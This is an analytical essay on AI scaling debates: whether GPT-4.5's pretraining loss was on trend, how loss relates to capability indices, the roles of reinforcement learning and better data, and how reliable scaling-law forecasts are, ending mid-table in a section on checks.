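Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later and strongly affects what a model can do.

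Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article. All the losses are approximate.

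| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of these six models, 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and its index was 10 points higher than GPT-4o's. People who said in 2025 that the larger run had improved the model were therefore right. The difference in the index is probably too large to be noise, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives another model, Gemini 3 Pro, an uncertainty range from about 2.5 points below its score to 4.4 above.

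But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index, even though its loss was 0.026 higher. It scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 are a cleaner comparison, because their losses are equal to three decimal places and o1 scored 15.5 points higher.

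Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their indices were 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode.

These figures strongly support the view that GPT-4.5 disappointed people because it lacked reasoning training. o1 had been on sale for months when GPT-4.5 came out, so OpenAI's new model was 5.5 points behind one it already sold. If reasoning training had added as much to GPT-4.5 as it apparently did to GPT-4o, the resulting model would have had an index of about 152, slightly above o3. We can't be sure the gain would have been the same, because OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5.

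Anthropic's index also suggests that GPT-4.5 was a fairly ordinary step for a model without reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The newer rate is about 16.6 points a year, so the older one was about 8.7. On Anthropic's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 130 in June 2024. Eight months at the older rate would have taken the frontier to about 136, and GPT-4.5 scored 137. This comparison assumes that the two indexes move in step, but it fits Karpathy's impression that the model was on trend, although by then people were judging it against the faster trend.

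### Whether the loss was on trend

We need to know what loss OpenAI forecast for GPT-4.5 to judge whether the training run went as well as it should have. Knowing that the loss was lower than GPT-4o's isn't enough. OpenAI published its forecast for GPT-4 along with the result, but has not done so for GPT-4.5.

The scaling law shows how much depends on this. Suppose that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute and that the floor on the loss for OpenAI's code is 0.68. That is the bottom of the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, according to overfeed.news, so the true floor is presumably no higher. The reducible part of GPT-4's loss was then 0.91 − 0.68 = 0.23, and the forecast for GPT-4.5 is:

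L = 0.68 + 0.23 · 10^(−α)

| Exponent α | Forecast loss | How GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 compares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.885 | Better than forecast |
| 0.07 | 0.876 | As forecast |
| 0.10 | 0.863 | Worse than forecast |
| 0.176 (from C4 web text) | 0.833 | Much worse |

We would suspect a serious fault if the last exponent were right, because GPT-4.5 would then have gained only as much as a sound run would have gained from 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. An exponent of 0.07 would mean that nothing went wrong. Researchers estimated the C4 exponent from much smaller models and different text, so there is no good reason to apply it to OpenAI's code. OpenAI's engineers must have had their own estimate. Their statement that the model met its target suggests that this estimate was low, but they also had an interest in calling the project a success.

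A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also weakens the comparison with GPT-4. The tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o generally uses fewer tokens for the same text, so each token contains more information and is harder to predict. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

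If the new tokenizer needs just 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 0.832 in GPT-4's units. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be 0.078 instead of 0.034, almost as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The comparison with GPT-4o and o3 is safer because those models use the same tokenizer as GPT-4.5.

According to the SemiAnalysis report mentioned above, the validation text that leaked into GPT-4.5's training data came from OpenAI's own code. If the 2026 figures rely on the same code, the error runs in the other direction and GPT-4.5's loss is misleadingly low. OpenAI calls its test text its "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that it has changed the text at some point, though not necessarily because of the leak.

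### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Marcus's reading of GPT-4.5 implied that later pretraining runs would also bring little improvement. For about a year, OpenAI's pretraining losses seemed to support this. Mowshowitz notes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He estimates that GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

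Then the losses fell quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, plotted OpenAI's figures against release dates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The factor depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

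Matching GPT-4.5's improvement of 0.034 over GPT-4 would take about a year and a half at the earlier rate and less than three months at the later one. overfeed.news reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen below 0.8, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's chart as support for what he had been saying for a year, that progress in pretraining had continued but attracted less attention than reinforcement learning.

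He is right that pretraining had not reached a limit by early 2025, because later models achieved much lower loss than GPT-4.5. His account less easily explains the flat years, when most of OpenAI's releases had about the same loss as GPT-4.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation for both the stall and the recovery. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements they could not yet use in a large model and the company kept acquiring computing power. Once they solved the pretraining problems, they could apply everything at once. gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud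 and GPT-6.2 left time for a few overlapping increases in scale.

gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. One alternative is that AI now speeds up the research itself. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to another burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027, according to Lorica. If AI assistance were the main cause, the losses of other leading developers should have begun to fall faster at about the same time.

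Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before, while Anthropic's had kept falling. This favours gw's explanation for much of the break in OpenAI's trend, since only OpenAI had a long stall to recover from. Because Anthropic's loss also showed a smaller acceleration, a cause common to both companies may have contributed too.

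Others doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact, and adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A common objection is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, calculated losses for the base models of 19 open reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three losses were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed when he used one instead of another. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may differ from open ones.

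If gw is right, the setback reading applies more to OpenAI's pretraining over two years than to GPT-4.5 itself. GPT-4.5 was the only model in that period to make much progress on loss, at a cost OpenAI was soon unwilling to bear. A more efficient method might have reached the same loss for less money, and OpenAI's competitors apparently found more efficient methods. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2·10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 did use ten times that amount, much more capable models have since used less than half of its compute.

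This supports Marcus's claim about cost better than his claim about a wall. Spending more on the methods of 2023 and 2024 brought a modest improvement at a very high price, and the changes that followed were at least partly changes in method.

### Why the capability index did not jump as well

According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in its trend in early 2026. If lower loss brings new abilities, both should have started rising faster then.

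GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index was 10 points higher. If every such drop were worth 10 points, a loss that fell by 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the index actually rises by 16.6 points a year. Even if falling loss caused all of that growth, a drop of 0.028 would be worth only about 3 points. Either most of GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o came from something else, such as better post-training, or OpenAI's loss on its own code now exaggerates how much its models have improved.

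Three METR researchers proposed another explanation in a note on 5 December. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of thought can score higher even if its base model has barely changed. Both indices let models write at length, so they measure the two together, and the balance between them has varied across OpenAI's models. METR warns that its notes are unfinished and have had less review than its reports.

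The explanation fits the models of 2024 and 2025 well. o1 and o3 improved by using more tokens, with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5 improved through lower loss, without a long chain of thought. For the explanation to fit 2026, progress in using tokens must have slowed just as loss began to fall faster, keeping the total rising at about the same rate. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence. The rough calculation above also suggests that this can't be the whole answer unless loss matters much less than GPT-4.5's lead implies.

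The first break came in 2024, when the index accelerated while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The second came in 2026, when the loss accelerated with no change in the index. nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that the first break was mainly in OpenAI's results. Anthropic's index began growing about twice as fast only in late 2025, which he thinks may be the same effect of reinforcement learning arriving later.

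Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress comes without a lower loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's index from its release date and its base model's loss, and it explained 90% of the variation among his 19 models. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. Loss and later training therefore seem to matter about equally for open models. Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for closed models like GPT-4.5.

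Pachocki's remark about mathematics amounts to a version of the threshold reading, in which an important ability appeared at a loss of about 0.76. But the models that did the mathematics had also received much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5, so we can't tell from the figures whether the lower loss was responsible. The threshold also became known only afterwards. Mowshowitz records a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

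### Compute and comparisons between companies

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see training compute there instead, which would help show whether GPT-4.5 was a failure of scaling. A loss that falls over time may reflect larger runs, better data or better methods. If loss were plotted against compute, a flawed run would appear above the curve, while a model that was merely small would lie on it. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. Karpathy's factor of ten is a rule of thumb about version numbers, and the developers' factor of ten includes improvements in method.

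We also can't compare GPT-4.5's loss with a competitor's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's code might correspond to a higher or lower loss on Anthropic's text. We therefore can't tell whether another developer with the same compute in early 2025 would have trained a better model than GPT-4.5.

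## Whether success by other methods counts for or against scaling

When o3 solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, both critics and proponents of scaling could cite the result as support. Critics could say that a new method had succeeded where scaling had failed, since larger pretraining runs had barely raised the score in four years. Proponents could say that OpenAI had scaled other things, namely reinforcement learning and the time the model spends reasoning. The same argument comes up when an ability results from better data, partly because people use "scaling" to mean several different things.

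### Four versions of the scaling hypothesis

The versions below run from the narrowest to the broadest. Inference is the stage at which a finished model produces answers.

| Version | Source of the ability | What the version rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | A larger pretraining run | Base models keep growing and still lack the ability, which appears only after other training |
| All training | More compute for pretraining and post-training together | Developers put many times more compute into training, divide it sensibly, and see no improvement |
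| Training and inference | More compute in training or while the model answers | The score stays flat despite more training, longer reasoning and more attempts |
| General methods | Any general method that can use more compute | Systems built on human knowledge of the task stay ahead as computers get faster |

The version of the scaling hypothesis that relies on pretraining alone is the easiest to refute, and the ARC puzzles are evidence against it, since even GPT-4.5 solved only about 10% of them. A defender can still say that a far larger base model would succeed, unless the hypothesis specifies the size at which success is expected.

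The general-methods version comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who called it "the bitter lesson" in 2019. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) summarise his argument in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, programs that relied on human expertise did well for a while in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but general methods of learning and search overtook them as computing power grew. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long chains of thought all fit this description. But so would almost any other success with neural networks, and this version can't be used to predict what the next model will be able to do.

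Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the hypothesis differently. Their weak version is that loss falls as a power law of compute. Researchers could refute it by finding that the loss stops falling, but it would interest few people if loss had nothing to do with ability. Their strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that no result could refute this version, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. That is a fair criticism of the strong version as people usually state it, but proponents can avoid the problem by naming an ability and a scale, as Snell and colleagues did for Llama 2 and the APPS programming problems.

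It also matters whether the claim is that more compute is *enough* to produce an ability or that it has been the *main cause* of past progress. If a better method produces the ability without extra compute, that counts more against the second claim than the first, since extra compute may still have been enough.

### Lakatos's test for a change of position

Both sides have changed their claims over time, and some changes are more defensible than others. In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such changes. He observed that scientists seldom give up a theory over one failed prediction. They keep its central claims, which he called the hard core, and adjust the assumptions around them. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain known results.

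The discovery of Neptune shows the difference between a specific explanation and a vague one. Astronomers assumed there was an extra planet, so they could work out where to point their telescopes. If they had said only that something must be disturbing Uranus, they would have learned nothing new.

For scaling, the hard core is that more computation brings more ability, and the adjusted assumption is that the computation has to go into pretraining. If proponents had changed that assumption only to account for o3, the change would be poorly justified. They can reply that Sutton had named search alongside learning five years earlier, and that the change implied something that could have proved false, namely that more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would keep bringing gains after o3. In March 2025, before the results were known, the writer Benjamin Todd made the loose prediction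 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep working through 2028. In October 2026, he judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four still were.

Critics of scaling can also commit in advance to what results would support or weaken their view, as Chollet did. He had argued that base models could not combine what they knew to solve unfamiliar puzzles, and GPT-4.5's low score two months after o3's success fitted that claim. He predicted that o3 would do badly on his harder benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and it did, so the new benchmark was not simply a retreat. He also said before GPT-6 Astra appeared that a rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress.

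LeCun's defenders have done less well. They replied to the chatbots' correct answers about tables by saying that answering isn't understanding. That may be true, but it predicts nothing. They would do better to name a task about physical objects that models trained on text will keep failing.

Critics are in a similar position with mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in the subject, and Todd records that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. A critic might now say that mathematics was a special case because computers can check proofs. For this to be more than an excuse, the critic must also predict that models will stay weak at work that is hard to check.

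Lakatos thought scientists could keep working on a degenerating programme for a while, since some recover. Two apparently rival programmes can also both be progressive. Chollet could be right that pretraining is not enough for unfamiliar puzzles even if models solved them because of compute spent on reinforcement learning.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number generation than for the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern, and says the smaller run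 seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

Epoch AI attributes the shift toward post-training to better returns on that spending. Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and much cheaper. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could match a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

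OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because the necessary experiments would have taken too much time and compute, it lacked enough suitable training problems, and competitors were pressing it to release something. These are outsiders' inferences, but they would explain the decision without assuming that pretraining had stopped working.

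GPT-5 is still a problem for the version of the scaling claim that counts all training compute. Total training compute fell while performance rose, so the gain must have come from a method that made post-training compute more productive. But the final training run is only part of a company's spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of the small model's data. The answer could determine whether the small model counts as evidence for or against scaling.

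Epoch AI's account also led it to predict that rapid growth in post-training compute would last not much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months. Tripling it then would double the total compute of the run, whereas tripling it at the start would have added only 2%. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had raised the possibility that progress would slow once reinforcement learning had scaled up to use the compute available.

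Progress had not slowed by October 2026, according to Todd. This doesn't refute either forecast, since both were hedged and developers rarely say how much compute each stage of training uses. Reinforcement learning may not have caught up yet, or better methods may have made up for the slower growth in compute.

### Dividing the credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much information from an hour of pretraining as from an hour of reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single right-or-wrong score, which carries at most one bit of information.

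Reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the base model can already do. Suppose a model tries each training problem 100 times. It has a 0.1% chance of earning any reward on a given problem if it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, but an 87% chance if it succeeds once in 50. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because base models had started to succeed often enough to earn rewards, and credits better data for much of that improvement.

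When two methods depend on each other like this, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. For example, a weak base model might score 1% on a test before reinforcement learning and 2% after it, while a strong base model might score 10% before and 60% after. The stronger base alone adds 9 points and reinforcement learning alone adds 1, but together they add 59. The other 49 points come from the combination, so a proponent of pretraining and a critic could each claim them.

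Pachocki describes other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces, which in effect credits pretraining with their successes. This explanation would fit any success of reinforcement learning, so testing it requires a further prediction. An obvious one is that the same reinforcement learning should help less when the base model has a higher loss.

### How much came from better data

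Better data can improve a model without more compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model recipes (the architecture, optimiser and training settings). They chose a published recipe and a public text dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset.

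Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each improvement, they calculated how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipe a 3.7-fold gain.

The data gain seems to come from better text rather than more of it. A balanced run with that budget needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText had about 9 billion. Strictly speaking, this is progress without scaling. But developers now often choose text by training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. That is a general method that uses compute, so Sutton's followers could claim this success as well.

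Multiplied together, the two gains would come to 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText even though it is a later and more varied collection, perhaps because legal opinions and medical papers don't help much with these benchmarks. The collections might have ranked differently on a programming test.

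The biggest problem is that the experiment was small, since a budget of 10^19 FLOP is one ten-millionth of 10^26. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They also think the main benefit of better recipes may have been to keep enormous training runs stable, which a small run can't show. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Such an innovation complicates the argument because it is a better method whose value depends on scale.

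According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the progress attributed to algorithms across the field might be due to better data, or much of it might come from a few changes that help only in large training runs.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Some evidence from much larger models comes from Sam McCandlish, who said that most Claude models of 2026, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

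The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. McCandlish was also arguing that regulators should lower the compute threshold at which their rules apply, and the figures help his case. But Anthropic was giving competitors information they could use, and it expects a lower threshold to affect its own models more than most.

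How much credit this leaves for compute depends on how fast methods have improved, which nobody knows precisely. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP used about five times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 did. Patel and Han cite an earlier estimate that pretraining methods become three times as efficient each year, with a range from 1.5 to 64. At that rate, three and a half years of progress would be equivalent to using about 47 times as much compute, far more than the actual fivefold increase. At Patel and Han's own estimate of 1.57 times per year, the progress would be equivalent to about five times as much compute, which matches the actual increase.

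According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, the size of the final training run has become a poor measure of scaling. A company could double its total compute, use the increase to find better methods, and train its next model with no more compute than the last.

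### Forecasts that were too slow

Overall progress has certainly been fast. Todd compared forecasts made since late 2024 with what had happened by October 2026, and found that most people had expected too little:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
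| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress by the widest margin. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

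Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looks at a different survey, whose median forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Todd, forecasting in August 2025, had expected a lower score even a full year later. Some of the surprise he describes therefore depends on whose forecasts he chose.

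These results count against the prediction that AI as a whole would stall. They don't show which version of the scaling hypothesis is right, because several versions predicted fast progress. So did some critics of pretraining, who expected new methods to succeed where larger base models had not. If one person credits pretraining, another credits reinforcement learning, and both had thought an outcome like the 94% on FrontierMath was 30% likely, then that outcome doesn't favor either view over the other.

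Todd's four drivers also advanced during the same period. Developers trained better base models, gave them more reinforcement learning, let them reason for longer and built better software around them, often in the same release. A benchmark score reflects the combined effect, so a forecaster can predict the score well while being wrong about its cause.

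## Which evidence would tell the readings apart

Predictions about new abilities often fail even when nothing unusual has happened. If a company forecasts ten abilities, and each forecast independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Commentators will probably discuss the failures and forget the forecasts that were right. So before asking why a forecast failed, we should ask how often such forecasts are right.

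### The record of forecasts for particular tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined another team's results on 46 downstream tasks. They checked whether each score followed a simple curve,

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on a validation text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved in this regular way. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose in an S-shape that is hard to extrapolate.

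Some of the irregular tasks did improve, so the 39% is not the chance that a forecast will come true. The figure also depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that a second study had also used, and found that scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

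A team at Apple got better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to each of twelve benchmarks:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and C is training compute. Researchers fitted the formula to runs with up to 6·10^21 FLOP and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on the GSM8K word problems. A more flexible formula fitted the small runs more closely but predicted the large ones slightly less accurately.

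The two studies are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Their method therefore works once an ability has begun to show, but the disputes in earlier sections are mostly about abilities that had not yet appeared.

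OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's coding performance across a much larger increase in compute, a thousandfold, but this forecast also relied on smaller models that already had some of the ability. OpenAI reported that performance on a single problem could get worse with scale, so it forecast the average over a group of problems.

On word problems, a standard fit seems unreliable when extrapolated a thousandfold in compute. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the smaller-compute models in the open Pythia family to forecast the performance of the one trained with the most compute, a procedure called backtesting. On 128 GSM8K problems, the forecasts were reliable only if they drew on a model within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When each model had 10,000 attempts per problem, performance rose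 more steeply with compute, but the forecasts were reliable only within a factor of about 30.

#### Forecasting from near zero

A newer method extracts a trend from models that almost always fail. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make a benchmark easier by degrees, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token. They then fit one curve to compute and help together. Leaving out its floor and ceiling, the curve is

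score = σ(β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help, β₁ to β₃ are constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More help has the same effect on the score as more compute, so small models with help provide the rising part of the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model without help.

The team used Marin's Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. On a competition mathematics test, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The method with hints was off by 3 points. Anyone who trusted this second curve would have mistaken its error for a fault in the model.

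All of these tests used models whose scores already existed, and the team's main comparisons leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero. The method also needs worked solutions to the problems. It is a promising way to forecast abilities that small models seem to lack, but nobody has yet used it to predict an ability that no model had at the time.

Better statistical methods can also make predictions more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used a neural network to learn the shapes of past score curves and got an average error of 2.0 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves. But accurate predictions don't necessarily show that a method is good, because training on the tested tasks can make scores look more predictable, according to evidence cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

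### How a small error grows

Even forecasts of the loss, which are better than forecasts of abilities, become fragile over long distances. Suppose the true law is the C4 formula used throughout, L(C) ≈ 1.87 + 2,415 · C^(−0.176), and that a developer has trained three models, with 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. Their true losses are 3.510, 2.964 and 2.599. Three points are just enough to determine the floor, the exponent and the remaining constant. If the developer measures the middle loss wrongly by 0.01, about a third of one per cent, the forecasts change as follows:

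| | Middle loss 0.01 too low | No error | Middle loss 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.73 |
| Forecast at 10^21 FLOP | 2.374 | 2.356 | 2.338 |
| Forecast at 10^23 FLOP | 2.138 | 2.086 | 2.028 |
| Forecast at 10^25 FLOP | 2.043 | 1.966 | 1.878 |

The error nearly doubles at ten times the largest run's compute and grows eight- or ninefold at 100,000 times. In the last column, a sound 10^25 FLOP run would miss its forecast by almost 0.09, and the developer would need over a million times more compute to reach the forecast loss under the true law. Someone who saw only the miss would suspect a fault in the run or a limit to scaling.

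Whether the forecast is too high or too low depends on which run's loss is wrong. If the smallest model's loss had been 0.01 too high instead, the forecast at 10^25 FLOP would have been about 0.025 too high, and a slightly flawed run could have looked sound.

Real fits use more than three runs, so some of the errors cancel out, but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. Small models are also unusually sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The team found no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to find an accurate one. A forecast can therefore miss because the developers tuned the small models badly, even if they trained the large one well.

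In the same study, the assumption about the floor changed how two designs compared. The designs differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range. When the team let each design have its own floor, the second seemed to overtake the first at sizes beyond those they tested. When they assumed a common floor, the first stayed ahead.

### Six checks

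If a miss is too large to be explained by forecast error, researchers can run further checks. The table shows the results we should expect under each reading, starting with the check that needs the fewest resources. For the artefact reading, it covers only the claim that the test missed an improvement, because the claim that no jump should have been expected is about the forecast.

| Check | Artefact | Threshold | Setback | Limit |
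|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the loss with its forecast | On forecast | On forecast, but not low enough for the ability | Usually worse than forecast | On forecast, or worse if the loss itself has stopped falling |
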